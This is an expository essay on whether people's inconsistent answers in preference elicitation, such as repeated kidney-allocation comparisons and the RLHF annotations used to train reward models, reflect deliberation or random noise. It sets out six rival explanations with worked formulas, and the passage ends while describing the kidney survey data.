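# Do inconsistent answers in preference elicitation reflect deliberation or random noise?

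## The claim and the rival explanations

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people to choose between, rank or rate options in order to learn what they value. Pollsters, economists, psychologists and AI developers depend on it, but people asked the same question twice often give different answers. Some researchers treat these changes as random error that will average out in a large enough sample. Others think they reflect how people make up their minds, because the changes are more common on some questions, and in some people, than in others.

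*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical doctor whom a health district asks whether medical resources should be shared equitably among all hospitals or sent where they allow the most patients to receive treatment. The doctor puts equity first one day and efficiency first the next, although nothing relevant has changed. The district cannot infer from these answers which option the doctor prefers. It also cannot infer that the doctor has no preference, since a person with a firm view can tick the wrong box. The answers rule out only a doctor who holds one fixed view and always reports it correctly. To learn more, the district would have to ask again, compare this question with others, time the answers, or ask for reasons.

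### Repeated questions and training on comparisons

Preference elicitation for AI usually uses pairwise comparisons. In a typical question from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A has waited nine years for a transplant and would gain 25 years of life from it; patient B has waited three years and would gain 15. Participants also see how many dependents each patient has, how much each drank, and several other features. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much weight a participant gives each feature, and can build those weights into a tool that makes or advises on similar decisions.

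In most surveys of this kind, each person answers each question once. To find out whether the answers hold, researchers have to repeat some questions. Psychologists do this routinely and call it test-retest reliability. Boerstler and colleagues scattered the repeated comparisons among dozens of others. They also swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features, so that participants would judge afresh rather than recall their earlier answers. Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that differ from their most common answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%. With two options, instability cannot exceed 50%, the level of a coin toss.

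The same either/or format underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to people's judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe three stages in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. First, human annotators compare two of a model's responses and mark the better one, or in some projects score a single response. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments by assigning each response a number. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that get high numbers. The reward model stays fixed during this last stage, so the language model is trained toward whatever the reward model learned from the annotators, including any errors.

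Reward models for comparisons usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores. If such a model is fitted to the doctor's two answers alone, the answers cancel out and both policies get the same score. The scores would also be equal for a doctor who thinks the policies equally good, one with a strong view who misclicked once, and one who had never thought about the matter. Annotators rarely rate the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, so the contradiction seldom comes to light and the one recorded answer is treated as a settled preference.

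Ghafouri and colleagues find three assumptions in this procedure: that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Most existing criticism concerns pooling, but unstable answers raise doubts about the first two assumptions. If one person's answers conflict with each other, it is unclear what preference, if any, there is to pool.

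### The claim

Keswani and colleagues gave people the same kidney comparisons repeatedly over several days. Answers changed more often on difficult comparisons and among people with complex decision rules, and somewhat more often where people took longer to answer. They conclude that this instability "is not just 'random noise' or 'stochasticity,'" and is associated with participants' mental processes.

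The researchers defined difficulty, complexity and deliberation narrowly. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers to the unrepeated questions, and counted a comparison as difficult when the two patients' fitted scores were close. They measured complexity by model entropy, which is how evenly a person's fitted decision rule spreads weight over the features. Entropy is low for someone who considers only years of life gained and high for someone who gives every feature similar weight. They measured deliberation by average response time.

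The words "not just" leave room for some noise, and Keswani and colleagues allow that certain participants' answers may vary stochastically, with attention or the time of day. They distinguish "legitimate" changes, such as a judgment that develops with exposure and reflection, from arbitrary ones, such as the effects of fatigue, and they want AI systems to follow only the legitimate ones. They also concede that choices alone, even over several sessions, do not reveal why a given person changed.

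The associations support well the modest reading of the claim, that instability varies across questions and people. They do not establish the more ambitious reading, that people change their answers because they deliberate, because a person with entirely fixed values and an imperfect ability to compare options would also switch most often on close questions. Boerstler and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in earlier and smaller kidney studies, say they have no causal evidence for any of the mechanisms they considered.

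### Six explanations

At least six processes could have made the doctor change the answer, and several can occur in the same person.

The simplest explanation is constant-rate error, a slip such as a misclick or a lapse of attention that is equally likely on every question. For example, someone who wants tea from a vending machine might press the button for coffee, and would do so as often if they loved tea as if they only slightly preferred it. Economists call the formal version a tremble model, which *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) traces to work by Harless and Camerer in 1994. Trembles can be called mistakes only while they are rare, because someone who trembles on most questions is mostly picking at random rather than acting on a preference.

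Strength-dependent noise is random variation in judging the options that reverses the answer more often when they are close in value. Suppose a diner likes lamb a little better than duck and detests liver. The diner's tastes never change, but on some evenings duck seems better than lamb and the diner orders it. Given a choice between lamb and liver, the diner always orders lamb. Under the usual interpretation, which Woodford (2025) describes in lecture slides, each option has a fixed value for the person, and the probability of choosing it depends on how far that value exceeds the alternative's. The causes may well be the same as those of constant-rate error, which does not depend on how close the options are. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) attributes to Fechner, in 1860, a model in which a person has a single true preference and makes random errors from carelessness, slips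 or weak motivation.

The tea drinker and the diner both have a preference before anyone asks, but people may not always have one. During a heat wave, a friend asks a woman whether she would rather holiday by the sea or in the mountains. She thinks of swimming and says the sea. A week later, after watching a film about climbers, she would have said the mountains. Both answers are sincere. Her preference is constructed, meaning that she assembles it when asked, from whichever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues draw this idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist John Zaller. In Zaller's account, people hold a range of considerations about a topic and sample from it when they have to answer. Economists have a related formal model, the random preference model, which gives one person several preference orderings and a probability for each.

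A father with two children and one spare cinema ticket takes his daughter one week and his son another. If someone asked him each week which child should go, his answers would conflict, and he would object to a rule that sent the same child every time. This is deliberate randomization, in which a person intentionally varies their answers because they prefer a mixture of the options to either one alone. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) looked for this behaviour by asking people the same question several times in a row and telling them so. A large majority still varied their answers, and forgetting is a poor explanation for this. In a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), they add that the variation occurred almost exclusively on questions where neither option was clearly better. Finding that answers vary more on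 difficult questions therefore fits intentional variation as well as it fits imperfect judgment.

Preference change is a lasting shift in what a person values or how they weigh considerations. For example, a man who usually chooses a burger over lentil curry might read about slaughterhouses, give up meat, and choose the curry from then on. Such changes surely happen, but they can account for only part of the instability that researchers observe. According to the publisher's description of *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices whether the trials are days or minutes apart. People's values rarely change within minutes, and even more rarely change back at the next repetition.

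Finally, the respondent may have no opinion to report. Suppose a pollster asks a passer-by whether the city should reorganize its drainage boards, and the passer-by, who has never heard of a drainage board, says yes. Such an answer is a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no opinion on the question but answers anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Non-attitudes are easy to confuse with indifference. Boerstler and colleagues observe that someone who is indifferent between two patients may pick a different one each time while following a stable strategy. That person's answers could be identical to the passer-by's, even though only the indifferent person has compared the options and found no reason to prefer either.

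Non-attitudes also overlap with constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish the two by the content of the question. They call a preference constructed when the question offers real considerations that favor different answers, and they call the response a non-attitude when the question offers no plausible basis for a preference. Someone has to judge what counts as a plausible basis, however, and an annotator may see one where the researcher does not.

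### Senses of "noise" and "deliberation"

Part of the dispute is about what "noise" means. An answer can count as noise because an observer cannot predict it, because its variation has nothing to do with the question, or because it carries no information about the person's values. Answers often have some of these properties but not others.

How unpredictable a choice is depends on what the observer knows. Random utility models, a standard tool in economics, add a random shock to the value of each option. The lecture slides *Stochastic Choice Theory (Ch 1&2)* (Im, 2024) describe that shock as the chooser's private information. The holidaymaker could say exactly why she picked the sea, so her answer is random only to someone who does not know about the heat wave.

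Even someone who knows the diner well can't predict the order on a given evening. The order still depends on the menu, since the diner stops switching when liver replaces duck. It is also informative, because ordering lamb six times in ten shows that the diner slightly prefers lamb to duck. By contrast, a participant might always click the left-hand patient to get through a survey. This person's answers to a repeated question look erratic because the researchers swap the sides, but anyone who knows the screen layout can predict every answer, and the answers contain no information about who should get a kidney.

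Engineers may want to remove even variation that depends on the question. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose an RLHF training method, built on the Bradley-Terry model, that is meant to make training robust to flips in annotators' stated preferences. The method lets the probability of a flip differ from item to item. Showing that instability varies with the question therefore does not show that the unstable answers should shape an AI system. To show that, one needs to know what the answers convey about values. Ghafouri and colleagues stress this point when they separate responses with no information about values from responses that are informative as long as the framing stays the same. They report an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and it is hard to see what value those scores could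 express.

"Deliberation" is just as ambiguous. It can mean taking longer, re-weighing the considerations, or intending to vary one's answers. Response time measures only the first, and a participant may take forty seconds because the choice is hard or because the phone rang. Re-weighing can be quick, because one glance at the number of dependents may be enough to change yesterday's answer. The father with the cinema ticket needs no time to choose on Saturday, because he decided on taking turns long ago. Economists use "deliberately" stochastic choice to describe people like him, whereas Keswani and colleagues use "deliberation" for the time and thought that go into a single answer.

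Their evidence bears most directly on two of these meanings. It counts against noise that is unrelated to the question, and it shows a modest link between instability and taking longer to answer. It bears less directly on what someone training an AI system on the doctor's answers needs to know, which is whether the doctor re-weighed equity against efficiency between the two days and whether either answer expresses what the doctor values.

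## What each explanation predicts

Economists and psychologists have turned most of the six explanations into formulas that predict how often answers will change, on which questions, and whether the unstable answers will be fast or slow. Many of the formulas predict the same things. The worked numbers are examples calculated from the formulas, not findings about real people.

### Slips and close calls

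Under constant-rate error, a person who prefers A picks B with a fixed probability, say 6%, every time the question comes up. A graph of instability against the closeness of the options would therefore be a flat line.

Strength-dependent noise predicts fewer inconsistent answers as the gap in value between two options grows. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual model. A person chooses x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0, where u is the value the person places on each option and ε is a random error drawn anew for each choice. If x is better, the person picks y only when ε is negative and larger in size than the gap, which is less likely when the gap is large.

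If ε follows a bell curve, the result is the probit model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. If it follows a logistic curve, which has slightly heavier tails, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. With d for the difference between the two scores, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

When d is zero, the two answers are equally likely. The less common answer turns up 20% of the time when d is about 1.39, and 6% of the time when d is about 2.75. Keswani and colleagues report average instability between these two rates in their kidney study.

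The rate of minority answers is lower than the chance that two answers disagree. If a person gives the minority answer with probability p, two showings of the question produce different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), because the minority answer can come first or second. A minority rate of 6% means that about 11% of pairs disagree, and a rate of 20% means that 32% do. Disagreement rates from a study that asked each question twice therefore need converting before they can be compared with minority rates from a study that asked ten times. With few repetitions, the minority share also understates how close a person's answers are to a coin toss. Someone who tosses a coin on each of six showings will have an average minority share of about 34%, because most runs of six tosses do not split evenly.

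Keswani and colleagues measure difficulty as −|d|. In the Bradley-Terry model, the minority rate is 1/(1 + e^|d|), so it must rise with this measure of difficulty whether or not people deliberate.

Another problem with d is that it measures the gap in value relative to the size of the person's errors. If two participants value patients identically but one makes errors twice as large, the careful one might have a gap of 2.75 and an instability of 6% on a comparison where the careless one has a gap of 1.38 and an instability of 20%. The comparison would seem harder for the careless participant in the fitted model, although the two agree about how much better patient A is. Even constant-rate error can produce the link between difficulty and instability when researchers pool people. Someone who misclicks on 20% of all questions will have smaller fitted weights than someone who misclicks on 6%,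 and so will seem to face harder questions. Only a difference in instability between easy and hard questions for the same person is clear evidence against constant-rate error.

Strength-dependent noise also predicts more instability among people with complex decision rules. Suppose one participant puts all their weight on life years gained and another spreads the same total weight evenly over eight features. For the second participant, the eight small differences between two randomly drawn patients partly cancel. If the features vary independently and by similar amounts, that participant's typical gap between patients is smaller by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. More of their comparisons are nearly tied, so they switch answers more often. Random clicking can also look like a complex rule. When someone's answers ignore every feature, the fitted weights are small, due to chance, and roughly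 similar in size. Model entropy depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so it can be high even though the weights are small.

Researchers can try to remove these effects by comparing questions with the same fitted gap, but this works only if the model describes the person's rule correctly. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) lists a wrong assumption about how someone decides as an obstacle separate from preference change and noise. For example, a participant might count heavy drinking against a patient only when the patient has no children. A model that adds up separately weighted features can't represent that rule, so it could be wrong about which questions are close even if the participant applied the rule perfectly and answered every repeated question the same way.

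### Noise that takes time

Unlike these formulas, the drift-diffusion model covers response time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* describes a person who gathers evidence over time and keeps a running total of the difference in evidence between the two options. The total starts at zero, and each moment adds a little evidence for the better option plus random noise. The person chooses the better option when the total reaches +a and the worse one when it reaches −a.

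The average rate at which the total climbs is the drift, v. It is high when one option is much better and zero when the person is indifferent. The threshold a stands for caution, since a person with a high threshold demands more evidence before answering. If the noise has unit variance per unit of time, then

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

and

mean time = (a/v) · tanh(av), which becomes a² when v is zero.

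The first formula can be derived from the quantity e^(−2vX), where X is the running total. The expected value of this quantity is always 1, because the upward drift lowers it exactly as much as the noise raises it. At the end it equals e^(−2av) with probability P and e^(2av) with probability 1 − P. Setting the average of these to 1 and solving for P gives the formula. The second result follows because the total rises by v per unit of time on average, so its expected final position, a(2P − 1), must equal v times the mean time.

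The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with 2av in place of d. What the diffusion model adds is the prediction about time, in arbitrary units:

| Threshold (a) | Drift (v) | Chooses the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 4.00 |

With the threshold fixed at 1, answers become slower and less consistent as the options get closer, even when the person's values don't change. A researcher who sees this pattern therefore cannot infer from it that the person was re-weighing anything.

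Raising the threshold makes answers more stable. With a drift of 0.5, doubling the threshold raises consistency from 73% to 88% and more than triples the decision time. If some people are more cautious than others, the slower ones should give more stable answers to equally close questions. Someone in a hurry has a low threshold, so their answers are quick and unstable. An indifferent person chooses each option half the time at either threshold, so the extra time doesn't make their answers more stable.

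Boerstler and colleagues set out to test three possible causes of instability, which fit this framework fairly well. The first is giving the decision too little time and attention. That would mean a low threshold, so unstable answers should be quick. The second is placing similar priorities on the two patients. That would mean a low drift, so unstable answers should be slow. The third is having to consider several feature differences at once, which could lower the drift, because the differences partly cancel, or make the evidence noisier.

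In a sample that mixes questions and people, slower answers can be less stable if closeness varies more than caution, or more stable if caution varies more. Keswani and colleagues include both the fitted gap and mean response time in one regression. If the fitted gap captured closeness perfectly, the remaining differences in response time would come mainly from caution and reading speed. The simple diffusion model would then predict that slower answers are more stable, or no different, whereas the study found them slightly less stable. But the fitted gap is estimated from a limited number of answers. If it misses part of what makes a question close for a particular person, response time will partly reflect that missing closeness, and noise alone will again make slow answers less stable.

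Even among a person's answers to the same question, slower minority answers would not settle whether inconsistency reflects deliberation or noise. Minority answers should be slower if people overturn their usual answer only after thinking it through again. The simplest version of the diffusion model predicts that they will be no slower than majority answers, because the total takes equally long on average to reach either threshold. But versions in which the drift varies from one showing to the next also predict slower minority answers.

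### One rule for the whole session, or one error per question

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) note in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that when the number of options is finite, as in any experiment, any random utility model can be written with each option's value as a fixed part plus a random shock. The shock can represent the diner's misjudgment of duck and lamb, or the holidaymaker's real change of outlook between the heat wave and the film about climbers. A good fit to a random utility model therefore does not show whether a person made an error or changed their mind.

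Answers to several questions can show more than repeated answers to one. Suppose a survey includes two kidney comparisons, and in each, patient A would gain more years of life but patient B has waited longer. At the start of every session, Ruth picks one rule and applies it to every question. She goes by life years with probability 70% and by waiting time with probability 30%. Omar always weighs life years against waiting time in the same way, but he makes a separate random error on each question, so he chooses A 70% of the time.

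Ruth and Omar look the same on either comparison alone. Each chooses A in 70% of sessions and gives conflicting answers in 42% of pairs of sessions. But Ruth chooses A on both comparisons in 70% of sessions, while Omar does so in only 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Omar gives one A and one B in 42% of sessions, and Ruth never does. If the survey repeated a comparison within a session, Ruth would always repeat her answer and Omar would change his 42% of the time.

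Researchers would test for this by looking for groups of answers that change together in the direction expected from a shift in one consideration. Finding no such groups would not rule out real changes of mind. If Ruth picked a new rule for every question instead of every session, her answers would look like Omar's. Answers can also change together without a new rule. Tiredness can last for a whole session, but it should make all of a person's answers more erratic, whereas a change of rule should move them consistently toward one kind of patient.

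Lotteries allow a similar test. Expected utility theory values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability. Say a person chooses between €30 for certain and an 80% chance of €45, and then between a 25% chance of €30 and a 20% chance of €45. The second pair has a quarter of the first pair's probabilities, so both expected utilities are also a quarter as large. If the person's taste for money varies and each choice follows the taste of the moment, this change cannot reverse the choice under any taste. A person who takes the €30 option 88% of the time in the first pair should therefore do so 88% of the time in the second. If the person's tastes are fixed and a separate random error is added to each lottery's expected utility, the gap between the expected utilities shrinks to a quarter of its size while the errors stay as large as before. A gap of 2 becomes 0.5, and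 the 88% falls to 62%.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid call the first model random expected utility. They find the second questionable, partly because its separate errors can lead someone to pick a lottery that is worse in every respect. This never happens under random expected utility, because no one who prefers more money to less would choose a worse chance of a smaller prize. People who sometimes choose a plainly worse option are therefore making some kind of error, in addition to any changes in taste.

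### Preferences assembled on the spot

Zaller's account of sampled considerations predicts that people will switch answers more often when their considerations are more evenly divided, and less often when they think more before answering. Suppose that 60% of the considerations a woman might think of favor the sea and 40% favor the mountains. If she answers based on the first one that comes to mind, she will say the mountains 40% of the time. If she thinks of three and goes with the majority, the figure drops to 35%, and with nine it drops to 27%.

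The diffusion model makes the same predictions. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a standard interpretation of that model is that the person samples information internally, for example from memory. The same equation can therefore describe both a constructed preference and noise that depends on preference strength. The two views disagree about what the samples are. The noise view treats them as imperfect readings of a value the person already has, while the construction view treats them as draws from a stock of considerations, with no existing value to read, so a different stock would give a different preference.

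If the inconsistency is random noise, a person's more common answer should stay the same when the setting changes, because imperfect readings still favor the better option on average. If it comes from deliberation, a film about climbers could bring to mind so many considerations in favor of mountains that they become the more common answer. Someone who has just thought about swimming will also probably think of it again on the next question about holidays, so related answers should change together, and switching should be less likely over a few minutes than over a few weeks.

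People often choose a safe lottery over a risky one, yet put a higher price on the risky one when asked to value each. Psychologists have long taken this reversal as evidence that people construct their preferences as they answer. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue that stable preferences can produce the same reversal if choosing and pricing involve different amounts of noise. Under their basic assumptions, a person who prefers the safe lottery should favor it more than half the time by both methods, but the rates can differ. Favoring it 95% of the time by one method and 60% by the other would be consistent with one stable preference.

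Group averages can be even more misleading. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer the safe lottery, 40 prefer the risky one, and everyone chooses without error. Then 60% of choices will be safe. If the 40 also price without error, but the other 60 find pricing confusing and favor the safe lottery only 60% of the time, then 36% of all prices will favor it. Most prices will favor the risky lottery, although nobody's preference has changed. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that any test of whether preferences are stable also tests the assumptions about noise and about how people differ, so the data may fail the test because those assumptions are wrong. They recommend collecting both choices and prices from the same people, because a change in one person's more common answer is much harder to attribute to noise.

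### Lasting change and no opinion

A lasting change in preference differs from the other explanations mainly in its timing. Suppose a person has a 2% chance each day of permanently changing their mind on some question. Two answers given a day apart will conflict 2% of the time, and two given two weeks apart will conflict about 25% of the time. Omar's errors are independent, so the interval makes no difference to how often his answers conflict.

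The two explanations also predict different orders of answers. A person who changes their mind once will give a run of one answer followed by a run of the other. Someone who gives three As and three Bs in random order has a one in ten chance of producing that pattern, because two of the twenty possible sequences have a single switch. A few answers are not enough to tell whether a particular person changed their mind, but an excess of single switches across hundreds of people would suggest that some of them did.

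Preference change also predicts more instability on difficult questions. Suppose a participant comes to care more about waiting time, which moves every score gap by 0.5 toward the patient who has waited longer. A gap of 0.3 in favor of the other patient becomes a gap of 0.2 in favor of the one who has waited longer, so the answer changes. A gap of 2.75 in favor of the other patient only shrinks to 2.25, so the answer stays the same. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* distinguishes preferences over actions from the moral values that inform them. The participant's new answer need not reflect a new value, since they may have always valued both life years and fairness to those who wait, and only changed how much weight they give each.

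People without an opinion are hard to model because nothing about the options determines their answers. In the best-known model, by the political scientist Philip Converse, they answer as if tossing a coin, so they contradict themselves half the time, whether they are asked again after an hour or a year. In diffusion terms, their drift is zero on every question, and if they also don't care about the survey, their threshold is low. With a threshold of 0.5, they take a quarter as long to answer as an indifferent person with a threshold of 1. So answers should be unstable both from someone who has compared two patients and found them equal and from someone who hasn't compared them, but the first person should be slow and the second fast.

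### Wanting a mixture

An expected utility maximizer never gains by tossing a coin to choose between two options, because the toss is worth the average of the two. If the sea is worth 10 and the mountains 8, the toss is worth 9, and if both are worth 10, so is the toss. To explain why people might want to vary their answers, economists had to give up this averaging assumption. In *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, Machina (1985) proposed that a person with fixed preferences can strictly prefer a random mixture of two options to either one.

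Suppose the father with the cinema ticket judges an arrangement by multiplying his daughter's chance of going by his son's. Always sending the same child scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest score possible. His answers vary because he has a stable preference for tossing a coin.

One might expect this kind of variation to look different from noise, but it need not. In 2015 Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki described people who choose their own probabilities so as to maximize expected utility minus a cost. The cost is convex, so it can make extreme probabilities unattractive and thereby reward randomizing. Take two options whose utilities differ by d, and let the cost of choosing an option with probability p be p·ln(p). The person then picks the p that maximizes

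d·p − p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = d, so the log-odds equal the difference in utility, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. Someone who deliberately varies their answers this way will switch as often on the same questions as someone who tries to give the same answer every time and fails, so no analysis of how often each answer occurs can tell them apart.

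Another reason to mix is that people may be unsure how to value things. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) describes this in its cautious stochastic choice model. The person has several utility functions, and each gives a lottery a certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money that would be just as good. The person values a lottery at the lowest of these amounts and chooses the mixture of available lotteries with the highest value. In symbols, if W is the set of utility functions, the person maximizes the minimum over v in W of v⁻¹(E[v]).

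Suppose a woman is torn between two ways of valuing money. Under the first, each euro up to €10 counts four times as much as each euro above it. Under the second, the cutoff is €50. One lottery pays €50 with probability 80% and otherwise nothing, which is worth €34 to her under the first and €40 under the second. Another pays €14 or €66 with equal probability, which is worth €40 under the first and €34 under the second. If she judges each option by the lower of its two values, each lottery is worth €34 to her. A coin toss between the lotteries is worth €37 under both ways of valuing money, so she prefers the toss.

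A person with random utility could have the same two functions but use only one at a time. If each function were equally likely to come to mind, that person would also choose each lottery half the time. But they would follow a definite preference each time, whereas the cautious woman considers both functions at once and hedges between them. A sure payment has the same value under every function, so her caution doesn't lower its value, and she tends to favor certainty more than expected utility theory allows. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that when the set of functions is finite, the desire to mix and this bias toward certainty always occur together. If the model is right, people who randomize should also be prone to the bias.

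Choices from menus with more than two options can reveal hedging. Random utility models satisfy Regularity, which means that removing an option from a menu never makes a remaining option less likely to be chosen. If someone likes a beach holiday best of three on a given day, they still like it best when one of the others is sold out. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that in their general model, with continuous preferences, anyone who deliberately randomizes for reasons other than indifference must violate Regularity for some menus.

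For example, suppose that a neighbor offers to hold a draw for the father's ticket, giving each child a 49% chance, with a 2% chance that the neighbor loses it. While the father can choose either child himself, he ignores the offer and picks each child half the time. Then his son falls ill for a day and can't be picked directly, but the neighbor's draw is for a later showing and still includes him. Under the father's multiplication rule, his best plan is now to use the draw about 98% of the time and pick his daughter directly the other 2%. Losing the option to pick his son cuts the probability that he picks his daughter directly from 50% to 2%, because picking her appealed to him only when he could balance it with an equal chance of picking his son.

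Regularity cannot be tested in surveys that show only two options at a time, such as the kidney studies, because removing one option leaves nothing to choose between. Satisfying regularity also doesn't rule out intentional variation, since people who vary their answers because they dislike extreme probabilities, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, never violate it. Some violations are not evidence of hedging. People sometimes choose an option more often when a clearly inferior version of it is added to the menu, which the hedging model cannot explain because an inferior option never improves a mixture.

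Pairs do allow a weaker test, of a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they should choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In the Bradley-Terry model the gaps add up, so someone who chooses A over B and B over C 73% of the time each will choose A over C 88% of the time. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that deliberate mixing must also break this condition somewhere. But changing rules can break it as well. Someone who is equally likely to rank three patients A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B will choose A over B and B over C two thirds of the time each, but A over C only one third of the time. A violation is therefore evidence against simple noise, but it doesn't show which explanation should replace it.

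### Telling people about the repetition

If choice frequencies cannot separate intended from unintended variation, researchers can use designs that make intention easier to detect. For example, Agranov and Ortoleva told participants in advance that questions would be repeated, which makes forgetting and a change of values unlikely explanations for switching answers.

Noise can explain why people change their answers to an immediately repeated question only if they evaluate the options again each time. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that they do not. They take the random part of each value to stay the same over immediate repetitions, and someone who has just gathered evidence has no reason to gather more, so noise predicts identical answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that if the noise arises when the brain computes value, each new look at the options produces a new sample, even when the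 question is the same. They accept that announced repetitions give convincing evidence that people like to randomize when the possibility is obvious, but doubt that the same motive explains switching when people do not know that a question will return.

The sequence of answers may help distinguish deliberation from noise. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, contrast noise, which is independent each time a question is shown, with deliberate mixing, in which later choices offset earlier ones. If the father alternates between his children, he sends each exactly twice over four weeks, whereas four coin tosses split evenly only 37.5% of the time. Unusually even sequences would therefore be good evidence of a plan. A less even sequence doesn't rule one out, because the formal models of deliberate mixing specify only the proportions, and a person could carry out a plan to mix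 by tossing a coin each time.

A person who plans should also answer more slowly the first time a question appears, since they can do their thinking then and only carry out the plan afterwards. But a slow first answer is weak evidence of planning, because people speed up with practice in almost any experiment and need less time to read a question they have just seen. Adamo and Coricelli also track the computer mouse, whose path bends toward the rejected option when a person feels torn. They expect noise to make this bend vary from trial to trial, and to make it differ between questions where the person switches and those where they don't. They expect the bend to stay about the same if people are instead balancing their choices across trials.

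A more direct approach is to offer people a coin flip between the two options. Someone who slips or misjudges is trying to choose the better option, so they have no reason to take the coin flip unless the options seem about equal and the flip costs nothing. Someone who switches because they want a mixture should welcome it. Both groups will therefore take the coin flip more often on close questions, where noise also causes switching. As a result, switching and taking the coin flip can be correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated.

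For this reason Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare proportions. Participants see a pair of lotteries four times, and later choose among five urns that give the first lottery a probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If people switch because they want a mixture, a participant who picks the 75% urn should choose the first lottery in about three of the four repetitions. The match should hold on average but need not be exact for each person, since someone who chooses the first lottery with a probability of 75% each time has only a 42% chance of choosing it exactly three times in four.

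Another test is to make people think longer before they answer. In the diffusion model, this means a higher threshold, which makes answers more consistent unless the options are equal. The father will go on alternating however long he thinks, and a person with no opinion will go on guessing unless the extra time leads them to form one. A further test is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. Someone who misclicked will reject the slip, and someone whose values have changed will reject the earlier answer. The holidaymaker can give good reasons for both of her answers, and the father will say that neither of his was a mistake. This test is imperfect because people can invent reasons for answers that had none, but it gives evidence about whether they stand by their answers, which choice frequencies don't.

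The table sets out what each explanation predicts for these tests, taking each in its simplest form.

| Test | Constant-rate error | Strength-dependent noise | Constructed preference | Deliberate randomization | Preference change | Non-attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (same person, closer options) | No effect | More switching | More switching when considerations are evenly divided | More switching | More switching, since small shifts reverse close calls | No effect |
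| Response time | No link | Close questions slow and unstable; cautious people slow and stable | Same as strength-dependent noise | Slow first answer, then fast, if the person has a plan | No clear link | Often fast and unstable |
| Longer lag between sessions | No effect | No effect | More switching, as earlier considerations fade | No effect | More switching, with no return to the old answer | No effect |
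| Dependence across items | None | None if errors are independent | Related answers change together | None required; choices may offset each other | Related answers change together and stay changed | None, apart from habits such as clicking left |
| Announced repetition | Rare slips continue | Switching continues only if people evaluate the options afresh | Little switching while the same considerations are in mind | Switching continues | Almost no switching | Unclear; people may guess again or repeat themselves |
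| Offer of explicit mixing | Declined | Declined, except near indifference | Unclear | Accepted, in the same proportions as repeated choices | Declined | Accepted or declined without a reason |
| Added thinking time | No effect, or fewer careless slips | Less switching, except at indifference | Less switching; the usual answer may change | No effect | No direct effect, though thinking may prompt a change | No effect unless an opinion forms |
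| Reconsideration of conflicting answers | Disowns the slip | Usually picks the better option | Can give reasons for both | Stands by both | Stands by the later answer | Has no reasons for either |

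## Kidney allocation choices repeated over days

Most of the evidence that instability is more than random noise comes from three surveys in which members of the public chose between hypothetical kidney patients. The researchers repeated some pairs over one or two weeks to compare each person's answers to the same question on different days.

### The same two patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues recruited participants for the first two surveys through Prolific, an online platform. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and participants could complete one session every weekday for two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. Patients had four features in Study One: decades of life gained, child dependents, drinks per day and past serious crimes. They had five in Study Two: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on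 the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Many people dropped out, and the researchers analysed only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, leaving 19 of the 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two.

The researchers meant half of the repeated comparisons to be uncontroversial. In one of these, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only five. A had also waited longer, had two elderly dependents while B had none, and had a healthier weight. B's only advantage was being able to work ten more hours a week. Participants gave A the kidney 99.2% of the time. In one of the controversial comparisons, A had a dependent and had waited two years longer, but B would gain 20 years of life and A only ten. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

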